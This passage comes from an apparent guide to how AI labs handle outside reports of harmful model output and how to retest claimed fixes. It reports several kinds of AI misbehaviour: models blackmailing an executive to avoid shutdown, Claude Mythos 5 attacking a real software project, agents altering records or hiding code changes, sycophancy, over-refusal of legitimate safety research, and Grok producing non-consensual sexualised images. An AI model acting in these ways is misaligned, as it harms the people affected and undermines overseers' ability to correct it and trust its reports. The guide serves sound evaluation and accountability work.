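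The rollback quickly achieved the first level and, temporarily, much of the second, because the old version lacked whatever the update had added. But a lab can use a rollback only when a flaw is new, because if every earlier version also gives the dangerous medical advice, the lab has no safe version to restore.

OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more guardrails. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account that followed on 2 May, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

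In its longer account of what went wrong, OpenAI says it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that, together, these changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. A lab can therefore respond to a great deal of feedback and end up with a worse model, because ratings record whether users liked an answer, not whether it was safe.

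OpenAI also identifies the decision that let the flaw through. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but managers launched it anyway, which OpenAI describes as "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' judgement, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.

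Later documents show that OpenAI kept part of that promise. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. Training a model on a score can improve the score more than the behavior it is meant to measure, so the results from early trials with real users are more persuasive. In those trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI also admitted in May 2025 that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. By April 2026, the GPT-5.5 card included tests for emotional reliance.

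The promise to block launches is harder to check. A published score is evidence that OpenAI now runs the test, but not that a bad result would stop a release. Better evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because testers disliked how the model behaved, even though its scores were good.

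## Reading published counts, payouts and response times

Labs publish very few numbers about the reports they receive. Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's public bounties, shows how many reports OpenAI has rewarded and its recent average payout. xAI has given typical response times on HackerOne, and Google releases occasional totals. Most of these figures cover security vulnerabilities, and the bounty pages change without notice, so each number needs a description of what it counts and a date.

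### The figures and their dates

OpenAI's security bounty has the longest record, though readers have to piece it together from news reports. Fortune (2023) reported 14 rewarded reports at the launch in April 2023, and The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported 50 by mid-June. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported 209 in March 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine reported 409 a year later. A few days later, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported 417, and two rewards in the new safety programme. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, probably written later that spring, reported six rewards in the safety programme.

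| OpenAI programme | Date | Rewards so far | Average reward | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Security | April 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 | Fortune |
| Security | June 2023 | 50 | About $786 | The Record |
| Security | March 2025 | 209 | Not given | eWeek |
| Security | 26 March 2026 | 409 | Not given | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Security | Late March 2026 | 417 | $590.95 (last three months) | Quinn |
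| Safety | Late March 2026 | 2 | $500 | Quinn |
| Safety | Spring 2026 | 6 | $250 (last three months) | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |

The programme's minimum reward is also $250, so every reward in those three months must have been the minimum. The first two rewards averaged $500, so OpenAI must have paid them outside that period. It probably paid them before announcing the programme in March, which fits the essay's claim that the programme started in July 2025.

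In the first year after Google extended its bounty to generative AI, it received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000. Roughly 23 of the reports, or about one in six, led a product team to mitigate a problem. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says an invitation-only AI event in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts AI-related payments for the year at $890,000. It also calls the event's 70 reports "valid", which would imply an acceptance rate of 100%, but Google says only that participants filed them.

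xAI has the clearest published response times. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI usually triages an issue within about a day and resolves it within about three weeks. The institute published this in July 2026, but the page it used was last updated in May 2025. xAI's bounty excludes model behaviour, so these times don't show how the company handles a dangerous answer from its chatbot, Grok. They may not mainly reflect reports about Grok's software either, because the same HackerOne programme covers the social network X.

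A third-party directory page for that programme, *X (Formerly Twitter)*, lists a response time of 36 days and a resolution time of 566 days. If the directory has mislabelled hours as days, the real figures would be a day and a half and about 24 days, close to what the institute found. Neither version is safe to quote until the units have been checked on HackerOne. The institute records the timelines for the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes it examined as "not specified".

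### What a low count can mean

Six rewards could mean that OpenAI's agents have few flaws, that few people looked, that the scope is narrow or that OpenAI judges reports strictly. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, the first explanation is the most likely, but outsiders can't know because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected and why.

Some evidence suggests that scope matters a good deal. OpenAI's safety bounty gave six rewards. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than twice that many jailbreak reports, but these would have fallen outside the bounty's scope. Skilled testers could evidently find serious output flaws in OpenAI's products, but this doesn't show how many agent flaws within the bounty's scope they would have found.

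A report can also be counted in a different category from the one a reader expects. OpenAI may move submissions between its safety and security programmes, so some flaws in an agent's behaviour could appear in the security total. Anthropic's channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is unpaid, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, so a table of rewards would show zero for it even if it received hundreds of good reports.

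Published figures usually leave out how many people looked for problems. The security company Sophos is an exception. About 420 researchers took part in its bounty in 2025, and it rewarded 52 reports, or one for every eight participants. OpenAI's security bounty had more than 4,500 sign-ups and 50 accepted reports by mid-June 2023, or one for every 90 sign-ups. But people who sign up may never test anything, so the two ratios aren't comparable. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, told The Record that many early participants were still learning and that OpenAI had relatively few systems exposed to the internet. OpenAI was Bugcrowd's client, so Ellis had a reason to defend the programme, but both are plausible explanations for the low ratio.

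Google's event in Tokyo illustrates how much effort and money can affect published counts and payouts. It produced half as many reports as the AI bounty's first year, and Google paid about $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 that year. Google had invited strong researchers and given them a reason to concentrate on AI. Its products probably hadn't worsened enough to explain the difference.

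A rising count is just as ambiguous. OpenAI rewarded 209 security reports in the bounty's first two years and about 200 in the third. At the start of the third year, it raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000, and it later released new products that researchers could test, such as ChatGPT Agent. The faster pace is therefore poor evidence that its security got worse.

Average payouts depend on how much a program pays for each kind of flaw as well as on how severe the flaws are. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* puts the average across its platform at $1,090 for 2025/2026, nearly twice OpenAI's $590.95. The flaws reported to OpenAI may have been less severe, or OpenAI may have paid less for similar ones. Comparisons over time will soon be even harder. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised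 the midpoints of its rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws more than fourfold on average. It also promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days. OpenAI's average payout should therefore jump even if researchers keep reporting the same kinds of flaw.

### Estimating how many flaws remain unfound

Comparing the findings of two teams that search separately can give a better idea of what remains to be found than one team's count. Suppose both teams look for types of medical question on which a chatbot often gives dangerous advice. The first team finds 20, the second finds 15, and six are on both lists.

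The first team found 20 flaws, including 6 of the second team's 15, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team also found about 40% of the total, so the total is about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The usual formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives the same result: 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain unfound. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

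With numbers this small, the estimate is rough even if everything else goes well. Five shared flaws would put the total at 60, and seven would put it at 43. It also depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it might fail | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The teams search independently | Both use the same AI tool or start from the same published jailbreaks | Too low |
| The teams search the same ground | One concentrates on drug doses and the other on symptoms | Too high |
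| All flaws are equally easy to find | Both teams find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones | Too low |
| The flaws stay the same | The lab fixes the first team's findings before the second team starts | Too high |
| The teams can match their findings | They count two wordings of one weakness as separate flaws | Too high |
| Every finding is real | Each team includes some chance failures | Usually too high |

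Reports are becoming harder to treat as independent. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and presents this as a sign of how much AI has changed bug hunting. Google doesn't give duplicates as a share of all reports, so part of the increase may come from a higher total. But if two teams ask the same model where to look, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and that overlap could make it seem that most of a chatbot's flaws have been found when many remain.

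Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to recognise, which could push the estimate the other way. If the teams in the example recognised only three of their six shared flaws, they would estimate a total of 100. And if the number of jailbreaks is infinite, as Google suspects, there is no total to estimate. The method suits a finite list better, such as 200 types of patient question that both teams agree on before they start. They would also need to agree how often the chatbot must fail before a type counts as flawed.

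Outsiders usually can't make this calculation from a bounty's published figures, because a count of rewards leaves out most duplicate reports. xAI, for example, may reward only the earliest valid reports when several people find the same issue. The lab has all the duplicates and could make the calculation itself. Two outside teams could also make it without the lab's help if they kept their findings from each other until both had finished.

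### Response times and the reports still open

HackerOne has defined resolution time as the time between a report's submission and its closure as resolved. A report that is still open has no resolution time, so it is left out of the average, and the longest delays are the most likely to be missing.

Suppose a lab received ten valid reports 90 days ago. It fixed six of them, after 5, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 60 days, and the other four are still open. The median for the six fixed reports is 20 days, but the lab had fixed only three of the ten by day 20 and took until day 40 to fix half.

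The mean is even more misleading. It is about 26 days for the fixed reports, but it would be 51.5 days for all ten if the lab fixed the four open reports today, and higher if it fixed them later.

This way of counting can also make a lab look worse for fixing old reports than for closing them unfixed. If the lab fixed the four old reports on day 120, the median for fixed reports would rise from 20 days to 50, but if it closed them as "won't fix", the median would stay at 20.

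Reports arrive at different times, so a lab can't always wait until every one is 90 days old. Suppose two of the four open reports came in only 20 days ago. They belong in the calculation for the first 20 days and should then drop out, because nobody yet knows what will happen to them. Statisticians handle this by working out, at each fix, what share of the reports still under observation remained open, and multiplying those shares together:

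| Day of fix | Reports under observation and open just before | Share left open by this fix | Estimated share of all reports still open |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 15 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 25 | 5 | 4/5 | 56% |
| 40 | 4 | 3/4 | 42% |
| 60 | 3 | 2/3 | 28% |

The estimated median is still 40 days, since that is when the share of reports left open first falls to half or below. A lab could publish something simpler, such as the share of valid reports it fixed within 30, 60 and 90 days of receipt, counting only reports old enough to judge. In the original example those figures would be 40%, 60% and 60%, showing no progress after day 60. xAI's three weeks might look much the same or much worse on this basis, but the institute's entry doesn't include the number of open reports.

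Under a new rule, Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its general bounty from 1 December 2026 if it rewards them with $10,000 or more. It will wait until at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers will be able to read real reports, probably from early 2027, but there is a similar gap, because serious flaws that Google never fixes won't appear under this rule.

### Five measures and how to improve them without improving safety

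A lab could publish the following measures to let outsiders judge how it handles reports. Each is useful, but each can improve without the models becoming any less dangerous.

| Measure | Definition | How the number could improve without safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Reports judged valid, divided by all reports judged | Accept trivial reports or discourage difficult ones |
| Time to first reply | Time from submission to the first answer from a person | Send quick replies with nothing in them |
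| Time to mitigation | Time from submission until a change reaches users | Block the exact wording in the report and close it |
| Share with a documented change | Valid reports linked to a recorded change, divided by all valid reports | Record minor changes, such as a new warning in the documentation |
| Recurrence rate | Fixed flaws that return within a stated period, divided by all fixed flaws | Stop testing for old flaws, or count returning ones as new |

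Acceptance rates have recently changed for reasons that have little to do with safety. According to Clubic's *Chasse aux bugs*, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, said fewer than one in 20 of the reports the project received in 2025 were real. The project ended its bounty in January 2026. The software company Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year and saw a sharp rise in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close without action.

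Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme after a surge of invalid submissions. When a company closes the channel that receives the most invalid reports, its overall acceptance rate may rise immediately. A high rate can also mean that people submit only what they are sure of, so a lab may never hear about more debatable problems, such as bad medical advice.

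A lab can easily speed up its first replies. OpenAI took two hours on average to confirm or reject a report in the early days of its security bounty, according to Fortune. That is impressive for a leaked chat, but clinicians could hardly assess 40 medical answers properly in that time. HackerOne asks companies to aim for a first human reply within three business days, so automated receipts don't count. OpenAI has a similar target, but only for security reports.

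Time to mitigation needs a clear end point, which output flaws often lack. Google says an issue may disappear and reappear as a model's training changes. A lab could therefore record a fix that nobody deliberately made, then find the flaw again a month later. Google's staff also can't always tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred attempts. If they close such a report too early, it never enters the mitigation figures.

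Google's one in six is the closest published figure to the share of reports that led to a documented change. It is a share of all reports, including invalid ones, so the share of valid reports that led to a mitigation was probably higher. Such changes are also easier to record for software than for models. In its security bounty, OpenAI credits the first person whose report leads to "a code or configuration change", but a lab that retrains a model on thousands of examples may not be able to tell which report caused which improvement. A low share could therefore reflect poor records more than poor learning, and a high share could include changes that left the model as it was, such as the DEF CON panel's edit to OLMo's model card.

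The labs' published figures above don't include a recurrence rate, though it may be the most relevant of the five to learning. Readers can interpret the rate only if they also know how many fixed flaws the lab retested and how it treats variants. If a lab retests only 5 of 200 fixed flaws and none recurs, that is very little evidence that its fixes last.

Some of these tricks become harder when a lab publishes two measures together. For example, a lab that fixes flaws quickly by blocking exact wordings will have a short time to mitigation, but it will also have a high recurrence rate if it counts reworded versions as recurrences. Outsiders would still have to trust the lab's count or test some of the fixes themselves.

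### What disclosure deadlines do for software, and for outputs

People who report software flaws often set a deadline after which they will publish the details. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to act beyond goodwill, and everyone else a date to ask what happened. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, currently publishes 90 days after reporting a bug, whether or not the vendor has fixed it.

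Those deadlines are getting shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will give other companies 30 days to fix serious flaws that its models find in their software, and 45 days to fix less serious ones. Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic argues that the old norms assumed fixes were made at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same bug, and that neither is still true. The new deadlines don't generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

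These decisions suggest that experienced reporters believe in deadlines, but they don't measure how much faster vendors respond. Deadlines also have limits. Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on some serious bugs that had already passed its 90-day deadline, so the threat of publication had not been enough to get them fixed in time. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 135,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos models, while maintainers had released just over 9,300 patches. These figures don't give a reliable fix rate, because the patch count may cover only some of the flaws. Still, the gap suggests that many maintainers lack the time and staff to fix everything, which a shorter deadline wouldn't change.

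Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast Anthropic's secretive programme for biological jailbreaks with its more open one for cyberattacks, and suggest that outside pressure explains the difference. Anthropic set up the open programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. Their explanation is plausible, but publishing a biological jailbreak may also be more dangerous than publishing one for cyberattacks, and comparing two programmes at one company can't separate the effects of pressure and danger.

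The comparison with software is weakest for recognising a fix. A software patch usually comes with a version number, and specialists can often inspect what changed. A lab facing a 30-day deadline to fix dangerous medical advice could block the questions in the report and announce a mitigation on day 29, even if slower retraining would have done more good.

In other respects a deadline suits chatbots better than software. After a software patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, which gives people time to install the patch. A lab can change a hosted model for all its users at once, so that extra wait is mostly unnecessary. A secret software flaw may also do no harm until an attacker finds it, but while the report stays open, patients can get the dangerous advice just by asking an ordinary question.

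## Retesting whether a reported behaviour was fixed

When a lab says it has fixed a flaw in a chatbot's answers, an outsider can check by asking the same questions again. A well-planned retest can also reveal whether the lab dealt with the underlying weakness or only blocked the reported wording. Showing that the report caused the change is much harder.

### Preparing the test

A tester should get the lab's written permission before retesting, even if the lab invites reports. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that offer their models through an API, which lets software send questions to a model. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a company could interpret that restriction broadly enough to cover benchmarking. The permission should cover the number of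 attempts, the accounts and the right to publish the results.

A retest shouldn't produce anything dangerous. For medical advice, the tester can pose as an invented patient, since nobody will act on the answers. For a prompt injection, the tester can plant instructions for an agent to forward a dummy file to another account the tester owns. For weapons questions, the lab could tell a test model to withhold something harmless, such as a made-up password, and let the tester try to extract it with the reported method. But this can't show whether a biology filter works, because a password won't trigger it.

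The tester also needs to write down in advance what counts as a failure and how many attempts to make. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of AI scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A retest can easily have the same faults.

The definition of failure must also stay the same before and after the fix. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes attacks on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. Counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack overstated the number of harmful answers by a factor of 2 to 3, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks carried over from one generation to another. A tester who counted every non-refusal before a fix but only harmful answers afterwards could find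 a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed. For medical advice, clinicians should define a dangerous answer beforehand and grade the answers without knowing which version of the model gave them.

The tester should keep a record of every attempt:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Dated model name and time of the attempt | A general name can refer to different models over time |
| Product used | A fix may exist only in the lab's own app |
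| System prompt, tools and sampling settings | Each can change the answer |
| Type of account and country | Rules and filters may differ |
| Full answer, including error messages | An outage can look like a refusal |

Hidden updates make retesting difficult. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine companies offer dated or versioned names through their APIs, but none of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version it uses. Someone testing in an app can record the date and repeat the test through the API, but can't be sure that both use the same model. Even with a dated name, outsiders can't verify that the filters and instructions around the model stayed the same, so they have to trust the company.

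A fix can also apply to only one product. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic says it largely handled some child-safety problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and is working on them in training for future models. Someone who retested only on claude.ai could miss the same problems in another company's app built on the same model.

### The original case and its variants

Suppose the lab that received the medical report announces a fix. The tester asks the original question 60 times, each in a new conversation, and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be above zero. If it were 5%, the chance of 60 safe answers in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the tester can put a 95% upper bound of just under 5% on the rate. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound. After only 20 attempts, all with safe answers,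 the exact bound would be about 14%.

The chatbot originally gave 8 unsafe answers in 40 attempts, and the retest produced 60 safe answers in a row. If the unsafe rate were still 20%, that would happen in about one of every 650,000 such retests, so the chatbot's behaviour has clearly changed. A single safe answer would have been very weak evidence, because answers to the same prompt can vary widely. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers generated ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, those answers included both the lowest and the highest possible score.

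Next, a clinician who has read the report but knows nothing about the fix writes 40 variants of the question. Some reword it, some ask about a similar drug, and some put it in the middle of a longer conversation. The chatbot answers 12 of the 40 dangerously, or 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. The underlying weakness therefore remains, even though the lab fixed the reported case.

The clinician shouldn't know about the fix, because knowing could influence which variants they choose. Someone who knew that the lab had added a filter for a drug's name might leave the name out every time. The test would then measure how easily people can avoid the filter instead of how often patients still get bad advice. The lab shouldn't see the variants before the retest either, or it could block those too.

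The interval also assumes 40 separate variants. If the clinician wrote only ten and the tester tried each four times, the 12 dangerous answers could all come from the same three variants. The evidence would then be closer to 3 out of 10, with an interval of about 11% to 60%. Adding new variants is usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

The failure rate on variants needs a baseline from before the report. A rate of 30% after the fix shows that the weakness remains, but not how much the fix helped. The lab greatly reduced the problem if the rate used to be 80%, but achieved nothing if it was already 30%. Even if none of the 40 variants fails after the fix, perhaps none would have failed before it.

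The reporter can solve this by writing and testing the variants before contacting the lab, then leaving some of them out of the report. The reporter may also be able to get a baseline later from an old version of the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. The tester should run the old and new versions through the same service, because cloud providers can add their own filters, as Microsoft does for OpenAI's models.

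Changing one thing at a time in some variants is useful. The UK AI Security Institute did this after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the institute gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far and let it continue. Staff then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, so missing information about the target was probably not the main cause.

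Training can reduce misbehaviour on the original tests without reducing it elsewhere, as Anthropic found in its own research. In 2025 the company published a fictional scenario in which an AI agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Many models blackmailed the executive. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios. Misbehaviour on the original tests fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples included better ethical reasoning. But training on scenarios close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of audits.

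The same pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This produced the same improvement on the original tests with about 1/28 of the data, and the model also did better in the audits.

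### Harmless look-alikes

To find out whether the fix made the chatbot refuse too much, the tester needs harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. If the reported flaw concerned doubling a dose of painkillers, a harmless question might ask for the normal adult dose printed on the packet. A clinician should decide in advance what a useful answer must include, because a chatbot can be unhelpful without refusing, for instance by telling everyone to see a doctor.

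Questions the chatbot should answer need a baseline too. If it failed to help with 2 of 40 before the fix and 14 of 40 afterwards, the lab probably reduced the danger partly by making the chatbot less helpful. Smaller increases are harder to detect with 40 questions, because the true failure rate could be as high as 7% even if the chatbot answers all of them usefully.

Refusals can also make other results hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused legitimate research tasks. A model can't sabotage work it refuses to start, so a tester should report refusals separately from tasks the model completed properly.

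### Repeating the test on the next model

The tester should run the whole set again when the lab releases a new model, to check whether the behaviour has returned. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study of code written by 12 models, four versions from each of three families. The study found that some kinds of security weakness persisted across versions and others got worse again in later ones.

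The blackmail scenario has had one of the most thorough retests by an outsider. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs for each condition. These are the rates of blackmail without any added safety instructions:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 91% | GPT-5.5: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 96% | Claude Opus 4.7: 0% |
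| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 99% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat: 72% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99% |

The Claude Opus 4 figure comes from Anthropic's original research, so its test conditions may have differed slightly, and Google's two models belong to different product tiers. Still, the improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic are far too large to be chance, and zero in 100 runs puts the true rate for this scenario below about 3%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* also reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

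Newer models may do well on the scenario partly because they recognise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified it as a test in its answers, and a commenter on the post suggested that this might explain the low rates. The scenario had also been public since 2025, so later models' training data could have included descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models trained before the scenario was published.

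Testing models on other scenarios helps guard against false reassurance. In the LessWrong retest, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never blackmailed anyone but leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models also did well on leaking and on a scenario in which an agent could let an executive die. Anthropic has since found related failures in new simulated settings, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code. So the improvement extends beyond one scenario, but not to every situation in which an agent might act badly.

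Retesting only old cases can make a new model look safer than it is. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 published jailbreak methods generally worked less well on newer Llama and GPT models. In the Gemma study, attacks that worked on one generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on another. Yet new attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3, up from 19.0% on Gemma 2. The size of that increase is uncertain because the researchers made only three independent searches per model, but someone who tried only the old attacks would probably have concluded that Gemma 3 was safer. Labs therefore need to test new models with new variants as well as the old attacks.

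### Grok after the curbs of January 2026

A Reuters retest of xAI's Grok drew wide attention. In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. xAI began limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still let people generate images without subscribing. X announced further restrictions on 14 January.

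Nine reporters then tested the Grok chatbot, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, telling Grok that the people shown hadn't consented. Using their own photos was a good stand-in because it avoided involving a real victim. The counts come from the full story, which NDTV republished as *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*:

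| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53% to 80% |

The results are strong evidence that the restrictions hadn't stopped the behaviour in the chatbot. But Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the images in such large numbers, so a tester who checked only that account might have thought the problem was mostly solved.

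It is unclear whether the chatbot improved between the two rounds, because the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a rise of about 3 percentage points to a fall of about 31. Reuters had asked xAI for comment five days before the second round, so xAI had a chance to respond to the findings, but it didn't answer questions about what it had changed. Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate reflected a new model, a new policy or chance. It also had no results from before 14 January, so nobody can calculate from these figures how much the restrictions helped.

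Grok described only seven of the failed requests as inappropriate. For the others, it didn't respond, gave a generic error or produced pictures of different people. Those outcomes protect the person in the photo, but a tester shouldn't assume that a safety fix caused them.

Reuters ran the same or nearly the same prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. This is good evidence that a company can prevent the behaviour. Reuters didn't report testing comparable harmless edits, such as changing the colour of a coat, so the comparison doesn't show how many useful requests those products refuse.

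Later checks measured different things. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that most of the Grok content it examined in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This finding describes what people made with Grok, not how often Grok grants such requests. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. Some of them could have been made before the restrictions, so they are better evidence about moderation than about whether Grok would still generate them.

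The company's intentions also matter. AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general have sued several of Elon Musk's companies. If their allegation is right, xAI intended some of the output, and testers would need to separate what it meant to allow from what it had promised to stop.

### Whether the report caused the change

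Labs replace their models every few months, and a flaw can disappear for reasons unrelated to a report. The new model may have better training data, or it may word its answers differently. One way to estimate the report's effect is to compare reported flaws with similar flaws that nobody reported.

Suppose a tester finds two groups of medical questions on which the chatbot gives dangerous answers 80% of the time, and reports only one group. Six months later the tester tries both again:

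| Group | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported flaws | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Similar unreported flaws | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

The unreported flaws fell by 40 points, so only the remaining 30 points of the drop in reported flaws can be credited to the reports. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reports. If the reported questions were about common drugs and the others about rare ones, a general improvement in training might have helped the first group more, even without the reports.

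The best protection is to choose at random which flaws to report first. A tester who finds 20 flaws could report a random ten, then report the rest after the retest. This would be wrong for any flaw that might seriously hurt someone during the delay, so it suits only minor ones. The tester also needs many attempts. With 40 independent attempts per group in each round, the 95% interval for the 30-point effect would run from about 5 to 55 points, and with 200 it would narrow to about 19 to 41.

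Facial recognition provides an older, less controlled comparison. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest accuracy gaps between demographic groups on gender classification, the task for which earlier audits had publicly criticised them. Their gaps on other tasks were still large. *Saving Face* suggested that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks tested. But some tasks are harder than others, so the comparison can't establish how much of the difference between tasks the audits caused.

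A good fix can make a report look less influential than it was. If the lab retrains its model to be more careful about all medicines, the unreported flaws will improve too. If that retraining caused 25 of the 40 points by which the unreported flaws improved, the background improvement would be only 15 points, and the report's true effect on the reported flaws would be 55 points instead of 30. A second comparison group that the medical fix is unlikely to affect, such as legal questions, can help, but it may follow a different trend.

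Filters that recognise testers can make an unfixed flaw look fixed. A lab might block the reporter's account or the exact questions in the report while ordinary patients still get dangerous answers to similar questions. With the lab's agreement, another tester could use an ordinary account that the team handling the report doesn't know about. If the two accounts get different results, those from the ordinary account are closer to what patients experience. Hidden updates are easier to deal with. The tester can alternate between reported and unreported flaws in the same session, so that an update during the test is likely to affect both groups.

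People also tend to retest the worst behaviour they have seen, and extreme results are often less extreme the second time, even if nothing was fixed. After Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved using the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

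But Mythos 5 was unusually bad even compared with older models. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of runs, while every other model held back in more than half. In a replay of the separate attack reported by the UK institute, Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of runs and three other models in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Some of the fall from 80% to 30% may therefore be a return to normal. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement.

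A lab can investigate causes more directly than an outsider can. It can train two copies of the same model, one with examples based on the report and one without, and test both on the same held-out variants and harmless look-alikes. Kutasov and colleagues compared training methods in a similar way. An outsider can ask whether the lab ran this experiment and what each copy's failure rate was.

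## Using records, audits and legal duties to check a lab's account

Retesting can show whether a chatbot still gives dangerous advice, but not why a lab rejected a report or whether anyone read it. That evidence is in the lab's own files, which outsiders can see if the lab agrees to an audit or a law forces disclosure. They can also check parts of it if someone else kept a copy.

### What only the lab's records can show

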